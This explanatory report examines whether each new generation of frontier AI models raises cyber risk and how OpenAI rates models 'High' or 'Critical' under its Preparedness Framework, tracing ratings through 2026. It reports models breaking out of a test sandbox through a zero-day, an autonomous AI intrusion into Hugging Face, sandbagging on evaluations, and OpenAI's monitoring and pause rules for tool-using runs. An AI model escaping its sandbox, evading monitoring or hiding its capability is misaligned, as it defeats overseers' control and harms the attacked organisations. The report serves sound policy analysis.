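# Whether each new generation of frontier AI models raises cyber risk, and how developers rate it

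## Cyber capability, cyber risk and what counts as a new generation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to write and check software, but a model that can find a flaw in a program can help an intruder exploit it as well as help the owner repair it. The large developers therefore test new models' cyberattack abilities and rate the results on their own scales. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to reach "High", the lower of its two cyber thresholds, and in September 2026 it rated a model "Critical", the higher one, for the first time.

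Such ratings start from cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find, exploit or defend against weaknesses in computer systems. Testers usually measure it without the safeguards (refusals, monitoring and limits on access) that help prevent misuse. Cyber risk is the expected harm from attacks. It depends on capability, but also on who can get the model, what they want to do with it, how well the safeguards work and how good the defences are. More capable models therefore do not always raise cyber risk, which can also increase when models hardly improve.

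### The stages of an intrusion

A serious attack on an organisation takes many steps, which security specialists divide in several ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses a seven-stage scheme by the defence company Lockheed Martin. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 15 goals that an attacker may pursue. Five stages are enough to follow the evidence on AI. Suppose an intruder wants the customer database of a mid-sized firm.

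1. Reconnaissance. The intruder learns which software the firm runs, which of its machines face the internet and who works there. Much of this is reading and sorting public material, which suits a language model.
2. First access. The intruder tricks an employee into giving up a password or uses a flaw in one of the exposed machines. A model can write the deceptive email, search for the flaw and write the code that uses it.
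3. Gaining privileges. A clerk's account opens few doors, so the intruder sets up a way to return, steals more passwords and looks for a route to an administrator's rights. A model can suggest routes and write the commands.
4. Moving through the network, or "lateral movement". The intruder goes from machine to machine towards the data. The work calls for mapping an unfamiliar network, remembering which password opens what, and staying out of sight.
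5. Reaching the goal. The intruder copies the database, encrypts it for ransom or destroys it. A model can pick the valuable files out of a large store and automate the copying.

Attackers were already seeking help at each of these stages by early 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. Some attackers asked about published flaws and the staff of target organisations. Others wanted more persuasive messages for email fraud, a way into a mail server with a stolen password hash (a scrambled form of the password), or a script to export mail from hijacked accounts. Most of the examples are requests for help with a single step, from people who presumably handled the rest themselves. Because the catalogue records only requests, it does not show how many of the attacks worked.

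A model's help matters most at the stages of an attack that take much time, money or expertise, which Rodriguez and colleagues call "bottlenecks". Speeding up a stage that was already quick and easy changes little. Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software can take an expert months, and a model that did it in a day would open attacks to people who could never have carried them out before. The researchers regard this sharp drop in the time, money and expertise needed as the main danger of frontier AI in cyber.

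A model must also get through the whole sequence of steps, so modest gains at each step compound. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and a model has one try at each, with an 80% probability of success (the numbers are invented). It completes the attack with a probability of 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. If the probability at each step rises to 90%, the chance of completing the attack more than doubles, to 48%. Real intruders retry and take detours, so this calculation is only approximate, but it shows why a test of single steps can miss a large change in a model's ability to complete an attack.

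At the start of 2026, AI systems were still weak at long sequences of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, described systems that lost track of where they were in an operation or could not recover from simple errors without a person. It also noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, has since reported one. Its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that an AI carried out every step of a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by itself.

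### Flaws, tests and help

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary covers weak procedures as well as weak code, so a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for any caller would qualify. In tests of AI models, the word nearly always means a software flaw. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit take different skills. Someone could notice that a program mishandles very long file names without knowing how to build a file that makes the program run an attacker's commands.

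A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explainer distinguishes the flaw from the exploit and the attack. Once somebody publishes the flaw, it becomes an "n-day". Attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch, but they no longer have to find it themselves. A model that writes exploits for published flaws has therefore shown less capability than one that finds zero-days, though it may still do a lot of damage.

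Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) and cyber ranges recur in the evidence. A CTF is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the player must recover a hidden string of characters, the "flag". It is cheap to run and easy to mark. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. According to NIST's *Cyber Ranges* leaflet, it may combine real and virtual equipment and can imitate internet traffic, web pages and email. A CTF usually tests one or two steps of an attack, while a range can test the whole attack. Some testers also convert results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

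Every such result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and computing budget. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early 2025 Gemini model, they allowed it 30 interactions per puzzle, each limited to one command. A model that needed 31 would have received the same score as one that understood nothing. They ran the tests with two different "scaffolds", the software that hands a model its tools and returns the results, to check that the findings did not depend on one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reports of third parties who used better scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities than tests before release had shown. Booz Allen argues that evaluators should assess the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability, and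 a high score can also mislead if the model met the answers in its training data.

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the tools otherwise available. If 20 of 100 novices solve a task using the internet, and 35 of another 100 solve it using the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points (again with invented numbers). Because uplift is measured against those other tools, a model may explain an attack well and still provide none if a web search explains it too. Uplift also varies with the person, so a result for novices does not carry over to a professional team.

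### Why a more capable model need not bring more harm

NIST's *risk* entry treats risk as a function of two things, the harm an event would do and the likelihood of the event. For cyberattacks it helps to split this further. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, work with four factors:

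expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Multiplying the first two gives the number of attempts. The table shows some cases, all with invented numbers. In each case, a successful attack does $100,000 of damage.

| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Old model, open to everyone | 1,000 | 5% | $5.0 million |
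| B. Better model, restricted access; shut-out attackers give up | 300 | 10% | $3.0 million |
| C. As B, but shut-out attackers carry on with weak tools | 300 and 700 | 10% and 2% | $4.4 million |
| D. As B, but shut-out attackers find a substitute as good as the old model | 300 and 700 | 10% and 5% | $6.5 million |
| E. New model no better per attempt, but attempts are cheaper | 3,000 | 5% | $15.0 million |

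In case B the success rate doubles, but harm falls by two fifths because the developer has withdrawn the old model and lets only vetted customers use the new one. With these numbers, harm stays below its old level only if attackers without access succeed less than about 2.9% of the time. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can therefore remove, could easily raise their success rate above that, as in case D, and restricting the best model would then do little good.

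Case E requires no gain in skill. Suppose that an attacker makes $20,000 from each successful attack on a small firm. At a 5% success rate, an attempt earns $1,000 on average. If each attempt costs $1,200 in labour, the firm is not worth attacking. If a model cuts that cost to $200, attacking the firm and thousands like it becomes worthwhile. The new victims may be poorer, but even if average damage fell by half, harm in case E would be $7.5 million, 50% more than at the start. A test that measured only the success rate would show no change between A and E.

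Murray and colleagues call these routes to greater harm "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims, which raises the damage). They modeled nine attack scenarios and estimated how AI changed each factor. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm, and no single factor explained the rise across all seven.

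These figures are judgements by experts and by language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact values. I think the pattern of disagreement is more informative than the totals. Nine specialists estimated one scenario in detail, and they differed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than about the probabilities of success. Capability tests mostly help estimate those probabilities, where the experts already differed least, so a developer that knows its model's score precisely may still know little about the harm to expect.

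Counting real attacks also does not settle whether new models raise cyber risk, because a rise in recorded attacks can come from AI, an unrelated cause or better detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but left open whether AI had raised the overall scale and severity of attacks.

### What "each new generation" can mean

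The claim that each successive generation of models is more dangerous can mean several things, depending on what "generation" means. It may refer to a developer's new flagship, the successor to its previous leading model, which is how the word is used from here on. It may also include point releases, which are smaller updates under nearly the same name, and variants, which are cheaper and faster models or ones specialised for a task such as programming. Or it may mean the best model from any developer at a given date.

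Whether cyber capability appears to rise with each generation depends on what counts as a generation. In an invented example, a developer releases a flagship that scores 50 on a hacking test, then a small, cheap model that scores 35, a programming variant that scores 60, and a new flagship that scores 58. The score rose from one flagship to the next, but fell twice when each release is compared with the one before it. The developer's best score did not change when the new flagship arrived, because the programming variant had already scored 60.

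The best score any developer has achieved on a fixed test also cannot fall, so the lack of a decline tells us nothing about progress. Only the speed of the advance and the size of the steps are informative. Cases B to D suggest that the model that matters for risk may instead be the best one attackers can get, which could be an older model or an open-weight one from a developer that never led the field.

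The main models of the three largest Western developers from August 2025 to the start of October 2026, by month of release or first announcement, are these:

- OpenAI: GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol (by June 2026), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026)
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026)
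- Google: Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026), Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026)

Model names are a poor guide to generations. GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming variant with a number that looks like a point release. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a higher number than Gemini 3.1 Pro but belongs to Google's line of smaller, faster models. Anthropic has several model lines, so "the next Claude" after June 2026 could be Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, depending on which model is treated as the predecessor. The time between numbered versions also varies, from about one month between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

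## How OpenAI decides that a model is High or Critical

High and Critical come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy the company first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests minor updates whose abilities have jumped unexpectedly, and internal-only systems that act by themselves through software tools and go well beyond earlier ones. A model's name or number does not determine whether the framework applies.

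OpenAI aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is a very high threshold for cybercrime. If each successful attack does $100,000 of damage, as in the invented cases above, it would take two million attacks to do $200 billion. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms, so a model below High may still be useful to criminals. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021. An attack that only a skilled team could carry out at that time would count as new if AI let a less skilled group carry it out, or made it much cheaper.

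### The two cyber thresholds

A model is High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing so, and either is enough:

- The model automates cyber operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets.
- The model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

To meet the first test, a model has to carry out a whole intrusion, from reconnaissance to stealing a database, against an organisation with decent defences. The second test covers only finding useful flaws and writing exploits for them, so a model that did both would pass even if it couldn't navigate a company's network once inside. OpenAI introduces the two tests with the word "including", so it could in principle rate a model High for removing some other bottleneck.

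Critical also has two alternative tests:

- With suitable tools, the model finds zero-days and writes working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened real-world critical systems and without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model devises a novel attack strategy and carries it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

A High model might run a familiar type of attack against thousands of ordinary firms. A user might tell a Critical model only that they want the customer records of a well-defended bank, and the model would work out a new way to get them.

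At High, OpenAI worries that automation could multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attack and defence. At Critical, it worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. OpenAI also warns that, even with no criminal involved, a High model that can act alone for long periods might escape its sandbox (the closed environment in which developers run untrusted software) or get around monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track the other risks.

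### What each level requires

OpenAI can release a model rated High only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To guard against misuse, it can rely on refusals that withstand attempts to get around them, monitoring that catches abusers before they do too much damage, or limiting access to people it trusts. For large-scale use inside the company, it needs safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI must also protect a High model from theft with strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring of its systems and independent security audits.

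A model rated Critical must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The April 2025 framework does not set a standard for these safeguards. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified one, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The commitment is strict as written, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard, and it did not say how demanding the standard must be.

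OpenAI may also relax its safeguards because of a competitor. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
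- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

If attackers have a good substitute, as in case D above, OpenAI's restrictions inconvenience its honest customers and prevent little harm. The clause affects only the safeguards, so a model rated High keeps that rating.

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because almost any monitoring is "more protective" if the rival's model is open-weight and has no working safeguards. Protection then depends on the first condition, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that one. OpenAI could have reason to invoke the clause soon. In December 2025, it wrote that it expected cyber misuse to be possible with any developer's frontier model. When the company restricted work on Astra in August 2026, Nick Mo, who runs the security firm Ridge Security Technology, told the trade press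 that open-weight models already had similar capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes him as saying that limits on legitimate customers only make matters worse. His claim about open-weight models is far from the rigorous confirmation that the clause requires, but OpenAI would have to make the same argument.

### From test scores to a rating

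OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available, to get as much out of it as a determined attacker could. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's parameters, the testers should also train it further for this purpose, since anyone could do so after release.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. These use proxies, tasks that stand in for real attacks, because a model can't be tested by letting it attack a real bank. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not give these scores. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

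The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or, if the scores stayed below the indicative levels, that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts working with the model to attack test systems, consultations with specialists or an outside evaluation. The scores inform the rating but do not determine it, since OpenAI calls for a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group might discount a high score if the answers had leaked into the model's training data, or a low score if a tool had failed during the test.

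A model that has crossed a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could lead to severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well each of them works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards or finds them insufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

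### When OpenAI "cannot rule out" a level

OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and scaffolds may bring out more capability after release. A model may also do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call "sandbagging". If OpenAI suspects this, it plans either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability.

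Tests can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, notes that some tests can help to rule out a level but can't prove that a model has reached it. A model that fails at simple hacking puzzles is unlikely to break into a bank's well-defended systems, but one that solves them all might still fail to break in. When models solve nearly all the tests, testers can no longer use the results to rule out the level, but they haven't yet shown that a model has reached it.

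In such cases, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Under this approach, OpenAI needs evidence to withhold a rating rather than to give one. The April 2025 framework does not set this standard. Its closest provisions are OpenAI's promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold and to include the uncertainty that comes from testing in its assessments.

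A precautionary High rating may therefore mean that a model can automate attacks, or only that OpenAI no longer has tests hard enough to rule this out. Two models with the same rating can differ a great deal in what they can do, and the date of a first High rating depends on how good the tests were as well as on the model. The precaution is still reasonable, because wrongly rating a model High inconveniences some customers, while the opposite mistake could let anyone buy an attack tool.

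With Astra, OpenAI distinguished between being unable to rule out Critical and rating the model Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same announcement as an assessment of Astra's capabilities as "critical". OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, writing in *Path to Astra* that after further tests it believed Astra met the threshold.

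OpenAI acted on the preliminary finding before the formal rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it used tools, including in training and tests.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, had four levels. The cyber wording of the two versions compares as follows:

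| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation, and cannot carry out parts of an attack | No such level |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | No such level |
| High | Without human help, develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out such operations from a detailed strategy | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
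| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels across all software projects, or novel attack strategies from a goal alone | Develops them in many hardened critical systems; second test unchanged |

OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no part in its work under the framework. Dropping Medium also removed the only number in the cyber scale, the doubling of speed.

The High threshold probably became easier to reach between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 text's example of a high-value exploit was one that breaks into an iPhone without the owner tapping anything, which is among the scarcest and most expensive kinds. The 2025 text refers instead to "operationally relevant" flaws, which can be far less valuable. It also changed the targets from "hardened" to "reasonably hardened". The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it refers to exploitation, while the 2023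 text referred to proofs of concept, which only demonstrate that a flaw is usable.

The threshold for Critical clearly came down. The first test in the 2023 version was close to unusable, because no tester could show that a model can break "all software projects". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to it in his commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and proposed "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" software instead. He also thought High and Critical were too close together, since a model that met both 2023 tests for High would be almost at Critical. OpenAI's revision moved in the direction he wanted on the first point, though its change log gives no reason for the new cyber wording. A 2026 rating therefore cannot be assumed to mean the same on the 2023 scale.

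The meaning of a rating changed as well. In 2023 OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the second rating was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. The 2025 version rates capability alone and judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI now calls its old method, which was to run the same capability tests again on the protected model, "flawed". That criticism makes sense, because a model that refuses every question in a test will score zero even if a simple trick gets past the refusals. Under the old rules, a released model could be rated no higher than Medium after safeguards. Now OpenAI can release a model rated High, because the rating describes what the model can do rather than the risk that remains after safeguards.

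Some commitments became weaker. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations, and that it would test models whenever the effective computing power behind them more than doubled. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it judges that a release calls for deeper tests, and even then "when available and feasible". It now tests models before release, and earlier in development if its forecasts justify doing so. It also replaced its yearly safety drills with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

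### The legal framework and the promised revision

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public sources do, or that give material help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 repeats the two tests for High almost word for word and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Tier 3 has the same two tests as Critical.

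Its definition of severe harm, however, includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is at least 200 times lower than the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework, yet the descriptions of dangerous capability hardly differ. The amount of harm evidently has little effect on where the cyber thresholds are set, since a definition that much lower should otherwise have produced lower thresholds.

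Under the legal framework, OpenAI must consider every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and must do a new assessment if it has reason to think the old one no longer holds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also report certain safety incidents to the authorities. The Preparedness Framework has a yearly review too, but no deadline for publishing the result.

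OpenAI announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July was part of the reason. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model had broken out of a test sandbox through a zero-day vulnerability. The April 2025 safeguards for High models apply mostly to release and large-scale internal use, but this attack began in a test. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the training and other internal runs in which models used tools.

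The company has since extended that monitoring. For models at least as capable as Sol, automated detectors now monitor all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. If the detectors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

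According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. The new version does not seem to have appeared, and OpenAI rated Astra on 1 September under the existing thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but apparently did not do so in time for the first one that did.

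### Who has the last word

Mowshowitz found the 2023 framework "very vague", and the complaint still applies to the cyber thresholds. OpenAI has not said how many systems are "many", or what separates a "reasonably hardened" target from a hardened one. Even the meaning of "without human intervention" can shift. OpenAI explained Astra's rating by saying that the model could do the work "without a person guiding each step". Taken literally, that wording would also cover a model that sometimes needs a person's help, which the threshold would not, though OpenAI may only have been putting the same idea in plainer words.

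OpenAI has a fair reason to treat scores as indications: the tests are proxies of uneven quality, and a fixed threshold would be only as good as the test behind it. Models also become too capable for older tests, so a threshold set in 2023 would probably mean little by now. But relying on judgement leaves room for wishful thinking, especially when a rating could delay a valuable product, and outsiders cannot check that judgement against indicative scores they have not seen.

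Mowshowitz wanted the technical team, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky releases and continued development. The 2025 framework gives the advisory group no veto. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. After the August announcement, John Strand, the owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown "again and again" that they needed meaningful outside oversight.

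The framework includes some checks. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, to let employees request a summary and raise concerns about violations, and to publish its test results and the reasons for major releases. It may also seek independent opinions or have outsiders test a model and its safeguards. These measures make it harder to hide an unfavorable result, and they give employees and the public evidence they can later use to hold the company accountable. But OpenAI decides when outside tests are worthwhile, it may redact what it publishes, and only its own board can overrule its chief executive.

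## OpenAI's December 2025 warning and the ratings that followed

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI reported in a post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), that GPT-5 had solved 27% of capture-the-flag puzzles in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming, had solved 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to keep improving, so it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, a cyber rating it had not yet given any model.

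This was a planning assumption, not a prediction, but press coverage made it sound stronger. OpenAI had given its report to Axios first, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* changed "could" to "likely". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* kept to "may", but quoted a security executive on "OpenAI's warning that new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risks". The Axios headline and the executive also used "high" to describe risk, when OpenAI had used it for a level of capability. Even a correct forecast that a model would reach High would not have been a forecast of more harm.

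Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for concern was the models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks (trying one possibility after another) more practical. But he said such attacks are easier to defend against, and "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

### A different definition of High

OpenAI linked its warning to the Preparedness Framework but described High differently than the framework does. According to the December post, a model is High if it can break into well-defended systems remotely through zero-days, or if it gives people real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The framework's threshold is lower for exploits, since the flaws only have to be operationally relevant and the attack need not work remotely. Its threshold for intrusions is higher, because the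 model must automate them from start to finish.

The difference could change a rating. Suppose a model helps a skilled team stay hidden inside a power company's network, but the team has to choose every move. That model would be High under the post's wording but might not be under the framework's. A model that independently finds and exploits flaws in poorly defended office software would be High only under the framework's wording. OpenAI bases its ratings on the framework, so the warning has to be judged against the framework's wording.

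The two puzzle scores also may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI's post did not say whether both models had the same puzzles, tools and number of attempts. Extra attempts alone can raise a score a lot. A model with a 27% chance on every puzzle would solve about 79% of them with five tries at each. The effect would be smaller if the puzzles varied in difficulty, and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the number of tries. Some of the rise may also come from specialisation rather than three months of progress, because the earlier model was a general flagship and the later one a programming variant. Later models kept improving. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test by September 2026 because the results no longer separated strong models from stronger ones.

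### How the warning fared as a forecast

OpenAI gave no date or probability, and a claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove. If the warning meant that some model would soon reach High, it came true eight weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a more definite prediction on 23 January. HackerNoob.tips (2026) reported that he wrote that the company would reach High "soon", and it did so within two weeks.

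The warning was less accurate as a prediction about each new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same month and rated it below High. The error mattered little for a company deciding how much to prepare, but anyone who took the headline literally would have been wrong about GPT-5.2.

Unlike ordinary forecasters, OpenAI also awards the rating itself, and it presumably had early results from unreleased models. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it treated that model as High as a precaution. The forecast could therefore come true without proof that any model could automate an attack.

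Matin's reassurance about detection is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own models took part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. This does not refute Matin, because the failure was in monitoring the attacking models rather than in Hugging Face's defences. But it does show that a developer may be slow to notice an attack involving its models.

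OpenAI did not mention the Critical rating in its December post. It gave GPT-6 Astra that rating just under seven months after it first treated a model as High.

### The ratings from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also released specialised security models alongside its flagships. GPT-5.5-Cyber was rated High by May 2026, according to *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and Expands TAC Program* (2026). In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The latest ratings are Critical for both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo*, 2026).

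| Model | Date | Cyber level | Stated basis or main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High | 27% on capture-the-flag puzzles; OpenAI treated no model as High before February 2026 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High | 76% on capture-the-flag puzzles |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Below High | Released before the first High rating |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | Precaution |
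| GPT-5.5-Cyber | By May 2026 | High | Press report of OpenAI's internal rating |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | By June 2026 | High | "A meaningful step up", but short of Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | By November 2026 | High | Press report of OpenAI's rating |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Zero-day exploits against a hardened browser and operating system, with other tests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Critical | Better than GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks |
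| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Critical | Working exploits in 53.5% and 50.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws |

Models with the same rating can differ considerably in capability. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as a clear advance in cyber, yet gave them the same rating as GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores rise more gradually on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The change from High to Critical falls somewhere between 32.1% and 42.4%, but the scores don't show where. Critical is the top of the scale, so OpenAI has no higher rating for more capable models.

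A new release does not always have the highest rating of its time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. On the same day, it opened the weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber, still rated High, to everyone in Daybreak Red, its programme for approved penetration testers and exploit developers.

A cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, has also received the highest rating. Infobae reports that it costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. Despite its lower price, Sol did much better in the test on recent browser flaws than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September, which scored 31.5%.

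### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI based Astra's rating on automated tests, trials by its own experts and outside tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch. It then builds an attack in stages, the last of which is "arbitrary code execution", the ability to run any command.

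Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence of Critical capability than it seems, because the benchmark uses published flaws and the Critical threshold refers to zero-days. A model earns full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts reaches code execution, so one that succeeds half the time on every flaw would score about 97% on average. OpenAI had also changed the scoring since GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, which raised scores slightly, and it suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

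OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and used fewer tokens, the units of text developers use to measure a model's work. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. The later figure of 31.5% for Astra appears to come from this test. It is the share of attempts that succeeded, whereas the earlier 100% counted the best of five attempts on each flaw. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of exploiting each flaw per attempt, it would exploit about 85% of them within five attempts. The scoring could therefore explain much of the gap, though memorised answers may account for some of it.

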